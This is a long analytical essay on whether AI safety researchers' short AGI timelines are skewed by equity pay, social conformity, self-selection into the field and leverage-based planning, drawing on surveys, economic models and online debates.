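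A sincere employee can still be wrong. Shortly before Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001, its staff had more than half of their savings in its retirement plan in Enron shares. This was partly because the company made its own contributions in shares, but many employees also trusted it. Most of them didn't see the collapse coming, even though they had better access to the business than almost any outsider.

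### Two people who put their shares at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the policy that May, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares, so he didn't lose his.

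He showed that he valued the freedom to speak more than most of what he owned, which makes it hard to believe he was inventing his short timelines for money. The shares didn't cause those timelines either, since his median was already around 2030 before he joined OpenAI in 2022.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he has a financial interest in how people value AI companies. Yet he publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and urged other researchers to demand different conditions, and any slowdown that followed would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI shares.

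Giving up the Anthropic shares supports Coxon's claim to be sincere. However, someone who expects the world to end or change beyond recognition by 2030 has less use for a fortune in 2035, so the sacrifice may have seemed smaller to him than it would to a sceptic. Resignations like these also reach the news because they are dramatic, while an engineer who quietly decides that AGI is thirty years away and leaves for another job gets little attention. Two famous cases therefore can't show how holding shares affects the beliefs of the thousands of employees who stay.

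### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its AI model, Claude. Readers of his farewell post argued with him and some of his future colleagues about whether he should accept shares in the company. One reader thought that, as a basic precaution, anyone who might conclude that further training is unsafe should not stand to lose huge sums by saying so.

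An Anthropic employee who owned shares said they had almost no effect on his decisions. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice himself thinking about his shares. Someone else pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Babcock's lawsuit experiments, in which warning people about bias didn't help, support this point. The employee accepted it in general, but thought his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside information distorted his views far more than the shares did.

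Carlsmith acknowledged in his post that shares create a risk of bias, and he also thought they could tempt a person who sees the danger clearly to ignore it. He decided to accept them for the time being and reconsider later, because he wanted to be able to donate and also cared about his own freedom, security and family. Refusing shares wouldn't have removed every financial motive, because people who annoy their employer can also lose their salary.

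The participants also discussed paying safety staff entirely in cash without changing their total pay. That would protect their judgement better than asking them to refuse shares and accept a large pay cut. Carlsmith noted that a pay cut would make safety work less attractive than building more powerful models to researchers who care about both safety and money. Anthropic's leaders seem to share some of the worry about motives. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, writes that the company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted he wouldn't be happy. Others reportedly pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching, so the company may not always get such candid answers.

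Everyone in this exchange was worried about decisions, such as whether to stop training a dangerous model, and hardly anyone mentioned forecasts. Shares give an employee a reason to play down the danger when making those decisions, and also a reason to expect rapid progress. An employee whose views closely followed her shares would therefore believe that powerful AI is coming soon and that the risks are manageable. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon believe that powerful AI is coming soon but reject the claim that the risks are manageable, so money can explain their opinions only in part. People who expect rapid progress may also be more willing to take a job that pays in shares, in which case they would have had short timelines before they owned any.

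## Do community ties and identity shift beliefs about timelines?

The Anthropic employee who said his shares hardly affected his views thought his friends distorted them far more. Many people who work on AI safety share offices, friends, parties and sometimes houses. A group like that can shift its members' forecasts without any financial incentive. Members may defend a belief because it marks them as part of the group, or trust one another so much that they count the same opinion several times.

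### Beliefs that mark membership

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studies identity-protective cognition, people's tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with groups they value. For example, a voter can lose friends by disagreeing with them about climate change, even though her opinion has almost no effect on the climate.

In Kahan's best-known experiment, he and his colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a table of invented results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream seems to work because 223 is the biggest number. Another version presented the same numbers as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. People who were good with numbers usually read the skin cream results correctly. With the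 handgun results, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. Later attempts to repeat the finding about numeracy have had mixed results.

A researcher's forecast of when AGI will arrive resembles a political opinion in some ways. Nobody can prove it wrong for years, and an unusual forecast may immediately lower her standing among her colleagues. But she also uses the forecast to choose projects, so she has more reason to be accurate than a voter does.

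Eliezer Yudkowsky seems to have had something like this in mind during the argument over Open Philanthropy's forecasts. He said he had long been telling people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs", which people use to say what sort of person they are. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks people are drawn to timelines because they want to have the "right" answer and because it feels like a game. She has seen people abandon promising projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster but worse ones.

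One reader told Elmore that detailed models sometimes give later dates than the mood at AI companies and San Francisco Bay Area house parties suggests. If so, more careful forecasting would reduce the social pressure. Yudkowsky's critics answered that anyone who believes AGI is close should say so publicly, so that others can correct them if it doesn't arrive. They also pointed out that Yudkowsky himself had made a prediction with a deadline in 2017, when he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

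### How a group can count one opinion twenty times

Sensible people can lead each other into a mistake even when none of them has a motive to be wrong. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in 1992 with a model of what they called "informational cascades".

Suppose the members of a group announce in turn whether AGI will arrive by 2035. They start out thinking "yes" and "no" equally likely. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. If the first two people say "yes", the third should say "yes" even if her own evidence points to "no", because she can infer that two pieces of evidence outweigh her one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her answer, and he too should say "yes" whatever his own evidence, as should everyone after him.

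If people follow their own evidence whenever the two sides balance, the group ends up repeating the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many people join. If twenty members voted privately on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. A cascade may rest on just two people's evidence, so one convincing public fact can reverse it, and people can prevent one by sharing their evidence as well as their conclusions.

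Sam Clarke raised a similar worry in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022). He suspected that people in effective altruism were treating one another's timelines as independent when they might all come from about ten people. One reader recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The reader questioned a couple of them, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was proved right about a year later. It was reasonable to trust him, but a dozen people repeating his view added very little evidence for it.

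Statisticians have a formula for how much overlapping opinions are worth. If $n$ equally accurate forecasters make errors with an average correlation of $r$, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

A correlation of 0 means you can't predict one person's error from another's, and a correlation of 1 means everyone makes the same error.

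| Forecasters | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 years, the average of twenty independent forecasts will typically be wrong by about 2.2 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average will typically be wrong by about 7.9 years, which is worse than the average of two independent forecasts. Adding more equally correlated forecasts hardly helps, because the group can never be equivalent to more than $1/r$ independent forecasts, where $r$ is the correlation, or about 1.7 in this case.

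The 0.6 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the errors in AGI forecasts until AGI arrives. Forecasters who never meet can also make correlated errors, for example by relying on the same misleading trend. Correlation makes a group more confident than it should be, but it doesn't make the group's dates too early. People who all relied on Cotra's 2020 report would have shared her mistake about algorithms, which pushed her date later.

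### Whom people say they follow

In October 2022, Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, who named the three sources they deferred to most on timelines. He and a colleague, McCaffary, analysed the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano came next.

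At the time, Cotra's median was about ten years later than Kokotajlo's, so the most popular outside source wasn't the most alarming. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. Some may also have claimed to think for themselves because it sounds better. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thinking counts as an independent view.

In a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), AI safety researcher Abram Demski says his timelines have depended heavily on whom he talked to last. His median estimate for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo.

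Tsvi says he has often asked people who are confident that AGI is near to explain their reasoning, mostly without success. He thinks they usually assume that because AI keeps mastering new tasks, it will soon master truly creative ones too, and he wants to know what justifies that step. He has also written that many people with short timelines repeat arguments they would never have produced by investigating the question themselves. He says they can't discuss these arguments in depth because they adopted the conclusion first.

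People replied that learning from others' arguments is normal, and that most of them check whether the arguments seem right. One added that this is how people form most beliefs they can't easily verify, and that it often works. Demski's side of the debate supports them. He gave specific reasons for expecting progress to continue, such as AI companies twice changing their training methods when the old ones ran into limits. He also withdrew one of his arguments when Tsvi found a flaw in it. His friends clearly influence him, but he doesn't simply copy their dates.

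Tsvi has a stake in this debate because he wants more support for slow projects, including research on increasing human intelligence. He says he has asked more than five funders about that research, and all of them dismissed it on the grounds that timelines are short. In a passage quoted under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he argues that this would be a mistake even if the funders' shared belief were correct, because if each funder separately backs the few projects that look best over ten years, a project that would help in thirty years gets nothing.

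In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), a critic describes members of the community who know little about AGI and "just trust that the community is probably right". The critic also argued that AI was a bubble because it wasn't making money for anyone, an argument that looks much weaker after Anthropic's growth in 2026. But the complaint about trust could still be right, because people can reach a correct belief by deferring to others.

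### Valentine's theory of doom

Michael "Valentine" Smith co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, and belonged to the rationalist community from 2011 until he mostly left in 2018. His 2025 essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that many members of the community carry distress from before they could speak, and experience it as a world about to end. In his view, agreeing that everything is terrible makes them feel heard but not comforted, so their alarm has to escalate. He compares this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. If AGI still seems imminent in 2028, he wants the community to stop and ask whether emotion is driving its forecasts.

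Valentine's main claim is that frightening predictions spread partly because they are frightening. He doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, and he told commenters he wasn't attached to the part about trauma. He says he used fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug" until 2020. His account is good evidence about his own experience, but people who have given up a habit can be too quick to see it in others.

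One commenter, apparently Tsvi, thought loneliness was a better explanation than trauma, because people who work on something nobody else cares about have few companions, and worrying together about short timelines is like "huddling around the fire". The same commenter claimed to be gloomier and more traumatised than most people there, but to have much longer timelines.

Others accused Valentine of Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone holds a mistaken belief without first showing that it is mistaken. One wrote that whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether leading researchers "were held as a baby". Valentine answered that frightened people would also produce persuasive arguments, so the arguments can't show which explanation is right. He has a point about persuasiveness, but readers can also check an argument for errors without knowing its proponent's psychology,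 as John Crox did when he found the faulty input in Cotra's model.

The most damaging reply was that 2028 was the wrong deadline. A commenter said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would prove few of them wrong. Valentine said he hadn't known that, because almost everyone he heard was worried about the next few years. His mistake supports his theory about what spreads, because after 14 years in or near the community, he had taken its most dramatic forecasts for its typical ones. Another commenter argued that there may be good reasons to pay extra attention to early dates, but those reasons aren't why early dates spread, so readers should correct for the drama first.

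### The wish for more time

Most people don't want to believe that disaster is close. Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". Another participant said he tended to relax until some announcement from OpenAI made him check whether he had been too optimistic. Valentine himself mentions people wondering whether to have children or save for retirement. Someone who adopts a short timeline to fit in may be much worse off as a result.

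Wishful thinking can push timelines in either direction. Many people who fear AI are technology enthusiasts who hope that a safe version would cure diseases and save their families. They should want AGI soon if they expect that version, and late if they expect to die. Simple wishful thinking would therefore lead optimists to predict earlier dates than pessimists with the same knowledge. Kokotajlo, Coxon and Hubinger don't fit this pattern, because they fear powerful AI and expect it soon. But pessimism can also be comforting, and one commenter suggested that believing in the end of the world gives people an excuse to ignore unpaid bills and dirty dishes.

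### Ways to test for social pressure

The evidence above about AI timelines is all testimony and theory. Kahan's experiment was about guns, the cascade model is purely mathematical, and people who describe their friends' emotions online are mostly guessing. Toby Ord's 2017 poll of his Oxford colleagues is weak evidence against strong conformity, since their median estimates differed by as much as 55 years.

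A reader of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* proposed a more direct test. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them someone else's, and ask again. Under one rule, a person should multiply her own odds by the other person's, so someone who starts at 30% and sees 60% should move to about 39%. If she moved to 60%, she would be copying the other person. The rule assumes that the two people have separate evidence, so she should move less if they had both read the same report.

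Researchers could also randomly assign people to discuss timelines with someone like Tsvi or someone like Kokotajlo, and record their forecasts before, just after and a month later. Some participants would hear only their partner's date, and others only the arguments. If the date alone moved people as much as the arguments did, they would be deferring to their partner. To look for identity-protective cognition, researchers could show everyone the same argument but attribute it to a respected safety researcher for half and to Gary Marcus for the rest.

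Researchers could test for social pressure by comparing people's anonymous forecasts with the ones they give in front of colleagues. Earlier dates in front of colleagues would suggest pressure to sound alarmed, while later dates would suggest a fear of sounding foolish.

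## Could self-selection produce the same pattern without any bias?

A group can have short timelines without anyone in it reasoning badly, if people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to join. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI soon. If 20% of them and 2% of the other 800 go into AI safety, the field gains 40 people who expect AGI soon and 16 who don't. So 71% of the recruits have short timelines, compared with 20% of the researchers they were drawn from, even though nobody changed their mind.

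Only the ratio between the two joining rates matters:

$$\text{odds in the field} = \text{odds among all researchers} \times \frac{\text{joining rate if they expect AGI soon}}{\text{joining rate if they don't}}$$

In the example, the ratio of the joining rates is ten, so odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4. If the rates were 2% and 0.2%, the field would be a tenth of the size, but the share with short timelines would still be 71%. The ratio is invented, but a large one is plausible because a researcher who expects AGI in sixty years has little reason to give up another career to join the field.

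Self-selection can also continue after people enter the field. Those who doubt that AGI is near may be more likely to leave, and the doubters who stay may be less likely to publish a date. The rates below are also invented.

| Stage | Rate if they expect AGI soon | Rate if they don't | People left | Share expecting AGI soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | – | – | 200 and 800 | 20% |
| Join AI safety | 20% | 2% | 40 and 16 | 71% |
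| Still there five years later | 75% | 50% | 30 and 8 | 79% |
| Publish a forecast | 60% | 25% | 18 and 2 | 90% |

Someone who read only the published forecasts would think that nearly everyone who had studied the question expected AGI soon.

### Who goes into AGI research and AI safety

The best-known data on group differences come from a later version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the forecasters by occupation and records the earliest year by which each seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The medians below are for predictions made since 2000.

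| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reported that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. She considered whether AGI researchers were too optimistic about their own projects, whether they knew more, and whether people who expected AGI soon were more likely to choose the subject. She hoped the shape of the data would distinguish these explanations. Overoptimism might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction, for example, while selection would make the AGI researchers look like the most optimistic part of the wider field. But with so few predictions, all three explanations fitted about equally well. She still found it hard to imagine that selection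 played no part.

Selection could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose AI researchers' forecasts follow a bell curve centred on 2051 with a standard deviation of ten years. If only the 10% with the earliest forecasts go into AGI research, their average forecast will be about 2033. With a standard deviation of twenty years, the same gap would appear even if the 44% with the earliest forecasts went into AGI research.

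AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* goes further, suggesting that selection makes experts' published dates too early, perhaps by decades. Even if everyone's errors are random, a field that attracts people who err on the early side will be wrong on average. AI Impacts attributes most of the gap to the smaller group, because losing a few optimists hardly changes the larger one. Similarly, in the example above, 17% of the researchers who don't join AI safety expect AGI soon, only slightly less than the original 20%. But AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. Its own surveys add to that doubt, because the median date given by published AI researchers moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023, about halfway to the AGI researchers' date. Sarma and colleagues repeat the warning about optimistic experts, but they cite AI Impacts for it, so theirs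 isn't independent evidence.

Those data describe people trying to build AGI. Evidence on safety researchers comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

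| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The differences are large, but the safety group made up only about 9% of the sample, and its average on every statement is a multiple of one-seventh, so it probably had just seven respondents. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field took part. The first statement also combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry, so someone could expect AGI in thirty years and still reject it.

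The industry group was the least convinced that existing methods could produce AGI. That doesn't fit the simple idea that money makes people optimistic, but the group was small, and a machine-learning engineer at an ordinary company has much less to gain than someone with shares in Anthropic.

### Hiring and pay in shares

Economists have studied similar selection among employees who receive stock options. In 2005 Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer asked why many firms give options to ordinary staff, who can do almost nothing to raise the share price. They found that the data fitted poorly with the idea that firms use options to motivate staff. The data fitted better with the ideas that options keep staff from leaving and that they attract the people who are most optimistic about the firm.

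For example, suppose one employer offers an engineer $400,000 in cash and another offers $250,000 plus shares with a market price of $150,000. An engineer who agrees with that price will value both offers at $400,000, and may prefer the cash because it is safer. One who thinks the shares are worth twice that will value the second offer at $550,000. The second firm will therefore attract mostly optimists, even if owning shares never changes anyone's opinion.

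Nittai Bergman and Dirk Jenter pointed out in 2007 that someone optimistic about a firm doesn't need to work there to invest in it, because she can usually take a cash salary and buy the firm's shares on the stock market. In their model, paying optimists in options makes sense for a firm only if its shares are overpriced or employees prefer the options to ordinary shares. They found that firms used options more widely when staff were likely to be too optimistic, such as after the share price had risen.

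This sorting may have been stronger at OpenAI and Anthropic, because taking a job was one of the few ways to get shares in either company while it was private. Anthropic's listing has weakened that reason for joining. However, the two studies are about optimism over a company's shares, and people can have that optimism without expecting a short timeline.

### Who answers surveys

A group that cares about AGI can sway a survey's result by replying more often than other groups. Müller and Bostrom invited people from four groups in 2012 and 2013. People who had attended AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied, because 65% of them answered, compared with 29% of the field's most-cited authors and 10% of a Greek AI association. The median forecast was 2040 both for the AGI group and for all replies combined, while the other three groups had medians between 2048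 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise the AGI conferences, which probably raised that group's response rate.

Sceptics can also opt out of surveys. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. Two came from the group of most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than that group's median. Three answers are too few to settle the matter, but they don't support the idea that everyone who ignored the survey agreed with Dreyfus.

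AI Impacts tried harder to check for this problem in 2023. It told researchers only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", offered them $50 and sent several reminders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't.

- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
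- Women were 66% as common among respondents.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

The first result suggests that the researchers with the most to gain financially were underrepresented. The last result would, if anything, make the survey's forecast date slightly too late, because respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. Most of the other characteristics had no significant association with forecasts.

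Grace and colleagues also found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive, so it's unlikely that committed believers dominated the survey. AI Impacts' longer list of conferences doesn't seem to explain the drop in the median between 2022 and 2023 either. In 2023, respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave a date for high-level machine intelligence that differed from everyone else's by only about three months.

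None of these checks shows what non-respondents believe, and a small difference in response rates could matter. Suppose 40% of the researchers invited expect high-level machine intelligence by a certain date. If 19% of them respond and 12.5% of the others do, the overall response rate will be about 15%, as it was in 2023, but that 40% will make up about half of the respondents. Comparing the gender or citations of respondents and non-respondents wouldn't reveal this, because those hardly predict timelines.

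Asking respondents what their colleagues think can help reveal a skewed sample. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that could have experiences of their own, asked participants to guess their group's median answer to a question about timing. AI research and policy experts guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. The report suggests that the survey may have attracted people with short timelines, or that social pressure keeps such people quiet, so others underestimate their number. AI Impacts' respondents seemed to consider themselves more typical, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about timing.

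Selection can be far stronger when people choose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at Harvard put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 40–60%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The wording and date also differed, and both questions were about danger rather than timing, but an audience poll can't substitute for a survey of researchers.

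### Did the belief come before the job?

Selection works before people join the field, whereas motivated reasoning should shorten their timelines afterwards, by more than those of similar people outside.

Watching the overall share of people who expect AGI soon isn't enough to distinguish self-selection from bias. In the example, 71% of those who join AI safety expect AGI soon. If half of the 16 doubters adopt the majority view, the share rises to 86%. It also rises, to 79%, if nobody changes their mind and the doubters are more likely to leave. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who quit.

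They would also need a comparison group. Applicants who narrowly missed getting a job or grant would be a good one. Suppose both groups have a median of 2040 when they apply, and five years later the median is 2032 for those who got in and 2035 for those who missed out. Of the eight-year shift among those who got in, five years would reflect news that reached everyone, and only three would be due to getting the job or grant. Inside knowledge or new friends, rather than money, could explain even those three years. Comparing colleagues paid in shares with colleagues paid in cash could help isolate the financial motive.

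The surveys above can't provide this comparison because they describe different people at one moment, but some of their results are still relevant. Grace and colleagues found that respondents' years in their field had no significant effect on when they expected high-level machine intelligence. If working in AI steadily moved people towards earlier dates, respondents with more experience should have given earlier ones. But each of the four experience groups had at most 65 people, many of the most optimistic or pessimistic people may have left the field, and probably few of the respondents were safety researchers.

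Field tested whether briefly reading arguments could change people's minds. He randomly assigned participants to read either a warning about AI by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Their beliefs barely changed, and he couldn't show that any passage had an effect. This fits the idea that people arrive with fairly settled views, but the experiment didn't test the effect of spending years in an office where everyone expects AGI soon.

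In Google's prediction markets, new employees were more optimistic than others, and overall optimism shrank over time. That looks like selection at hiring followed by correction, which is the opposite of what motivated reasoning predicts. However, Google's traders got much quicker feedback than AGI forecasters do.

Individual careers are harder to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo had a short timeline before he joined OpenAI, but he had worked with AI Impacts by 2021, so the wider community may already have influenced him. Ajeya Cotra shortened her timeline by ten years while she was at Open Philanthropy, but the median timeline among published AI researchers shortened by more than a decade soon afterwards, so her job may not explain the change.

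### What the field's agreement tells an outsider

Self-selection, rather than bias, may explain why safety researchers agree that AGI is near, but it may also make their agreement poor evidence. If a field admitted only people who expected AGI soon, its members would all predict short timelines whether AGI was five years away or fifty, so an outsider would learn nothing about when it will arrive by polling them.

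Real fields select their members less strictly, so those members' opinions carry some information. Suppose new evidence raises the share of all researchers who expect AGI soon from 20% to 30%. If joining rates stay the same, the share among AI safety researchers rises from 71% to 81%. A randomly chosen researcher becomes 1.5 times as likely to say "soon", but a randomly chosen safety researcher becomes only 1.14 times as likely. Hearing "soon" from the safety researcher should therefore change a listener's mind less.

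The outsider also doesn't know the joining rates. If people who expected AGI soon had been twenty times as likely to join as others, instead of ten times, they would make up 83% of the field without any new evidence. A large majority for short timelines could therefore mean that the case for them is strong, or only that few other people want to join the field.

Safety researchers' opinions are more informative on questions that didn't affect who joined the field. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, acknowledges that everyone approached already accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the experts disagreed about much else. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Entering the field didn't require a particular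 view on that question, so selection is less likely to have determined their answers. The sample is still incomplete, because nobody from MIRI was available.

### Selection among sceptics

Defenders of short timelines reply that selection shapes the sceptical groups too. Some people who become convinced that AGI is near leave their professions to work on it, which leaves the remaining economists, physicists and professional forecasters more sceptical as a group. This is true, but the effect is usually small. In the first example, selection only lowered the share of other researchers who expected AGI soon from 20% to 17%. The effect could be larger in a small group. If 20 out of 100 forecasters expected AGI soon and half of those 20 left to work on AI, the share among the rest would fall to 11%.

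Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for their forecasting records. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a repeated survey about AI, most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others did very well on a public site for geopolitical forecasts. Such contests may favour people who expect slow change, because the safe answer to many short-term political questions is that nothing dramatic will happen. That expectation could mislead them about a technology that is improving fast.

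But the tournaments selected people for accuracy, and forecasters didn't have to doubt AGI to do well. A safety organisation recruits from people who already think its subject is urgent, so it selects people by their timelines much more directly. Averaging the two groups' dates might not cancel out these selection effects, because nobody has measured how strong either one is.

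## Do people plan for short timelines without believing in them?

Safety researchers who prepare for AGI by 2030 without thinking it likely can defend the choice by arguing that their work has more leverage in that scenario, meaning that the same amount of work does more good than it would if AGI came later.

### Why prepare for the less likely case?

The standard version of the argument is in Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared safety work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years. He accepted that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive in the later period, but gave two reasons to favour work aimed at the earlier one. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so one more researcher makes a bigger difference. Researchers also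 have a better idea of what would be useful soon than of what would be useful in fifty years.

The first reason depends on diminishing returns. If nobody knows how hard a problem is to within several factors of ten, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years of work is about as likely to solve it as going from 10,000 to 20,000. One extra researcher-year is then worth ten times as much in the world where the total is only 1,000. In symbols, with $p$ for the probability of each scenario, $n$ for how well today's work fits it and $r$ for the total work it will receive:

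$$\frac{\text{value of early work}}{\text{value of late work}} = \frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{early}}}{n_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{late}}}{r_{\text{early}}}$$

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AI is about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI, even though the researchers thought early AI less than a quarter as likely.

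The individual estimates varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the last ratio alone. Using the lowest estimate of every ratio favours late work by about eight to one, while using the highest favours early work by about 150 to one. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's figures to another's could reverse the conclusion.

His formula also assumes that work done today doesn't attract more people later. In a second model, he assumed that it does, so that a 1% boost to the work on a problem now is still a 1% boost whenever the solution is needed. Early scenarios then lose the advantage of having fewer people work on them in future, and work on late scenarios is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early ones. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and concluded, weakly, that people should pay more attention to early scenarios.

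### Inferring a forecast from a budget

Suppose a funder thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance of arriving later. She gives work aimed at the early scenario a leverage of 3 and work aimed at the later one a leverage of 0.5. Multiplying each probability by its leverage gives 0.6 for early AGI and 0.4 for later AGI. If her returns diminish in the way Cotton-Barratt assumed, the good done by one more dollar spent on a scenario is proportional to that product divided by what she has already spent there. She then does the most good by spending 60% of her budget on early AGI, even though she thinks it only 20% likely. If her returns didn't diminish at all, she should spend her whole budget on early AGI.

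An observer who took her budget for a forecast would overestimate her probability threefold. To recover what she believes, he has to divide by the leverage:

$$\text{odds she gives early AGI} = \frac{\text{odds implied by her spending}}{\text{leverage of early work relative to late work}}$$

Her spending alone implies odds of 6 to 4, but early work has six times the leverage of late work, so her real odds are 1 to 4. An observer who doesn't know the leverage can't tell which of the rows below applies to her.

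| Leverage of early work relative to late work | Belief in early AGI that fits a 60% budget share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 12 | 11% |

Urgent spending is therefore poor evidence that an organisation's forecast is biased. But a biased organisation can use the same table as an excuse, by claiming afterwards that it was thinking about leverage. A researcher who wants to keep her urgent project can justify it by exaggerating either its leverage or how soon AI will arrive, and the exaggerated leverage is harder to check because no date will pass that proves it wrong.

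The argument does not support a stated forecast. If someone says there is an even chance of AGI by 2030, the usefulness of preparing for 2030 is no reason to believe them.

### Where Open Philanthropy aimed its grants

Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy's long timelines controlled its grants. In reply, a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who seemed familiar with the organisation thought that most of its AI safety money had gone to scenarios in which AI came in under 30 years and was more dangerous than the organisation's supposed official view implied. The commenter said many staff considered those scenarios easier to influence. Many also expected AI within 30 years, according to the commenter, but the grants could have had the same aim even if no staff expected it that soon. The former CHAI researcher agreed, writing that people "almost always want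 to act on shorter timelines".

The commenter's main evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy's post *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* says that AI would still have been one of the organisation's focus areas if that chance had been negligible, but with a lower priority. Open Philanthropy published the estimate, so outsiders didn't have to guess it from the grants.

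However, nobody in the discussion sorted the grants by scenario, and the commenter described the claim only as "my sense." Sorting the grants would be hard, because research on making AI systems reliable could help whether transformative AI came in 2030 or 2060.

Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied, and compared Open Philanthropy to an expert in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, while others are shouting for people to get to the lifeboats. He also thought that funders who mostly expect AI to be far off, but pay for papers just in case, tend to get papers that do more harm than good. The commenter replied that for the comparison to be accurate, the expert would also have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early.

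### Who should prepare for later scenarios?

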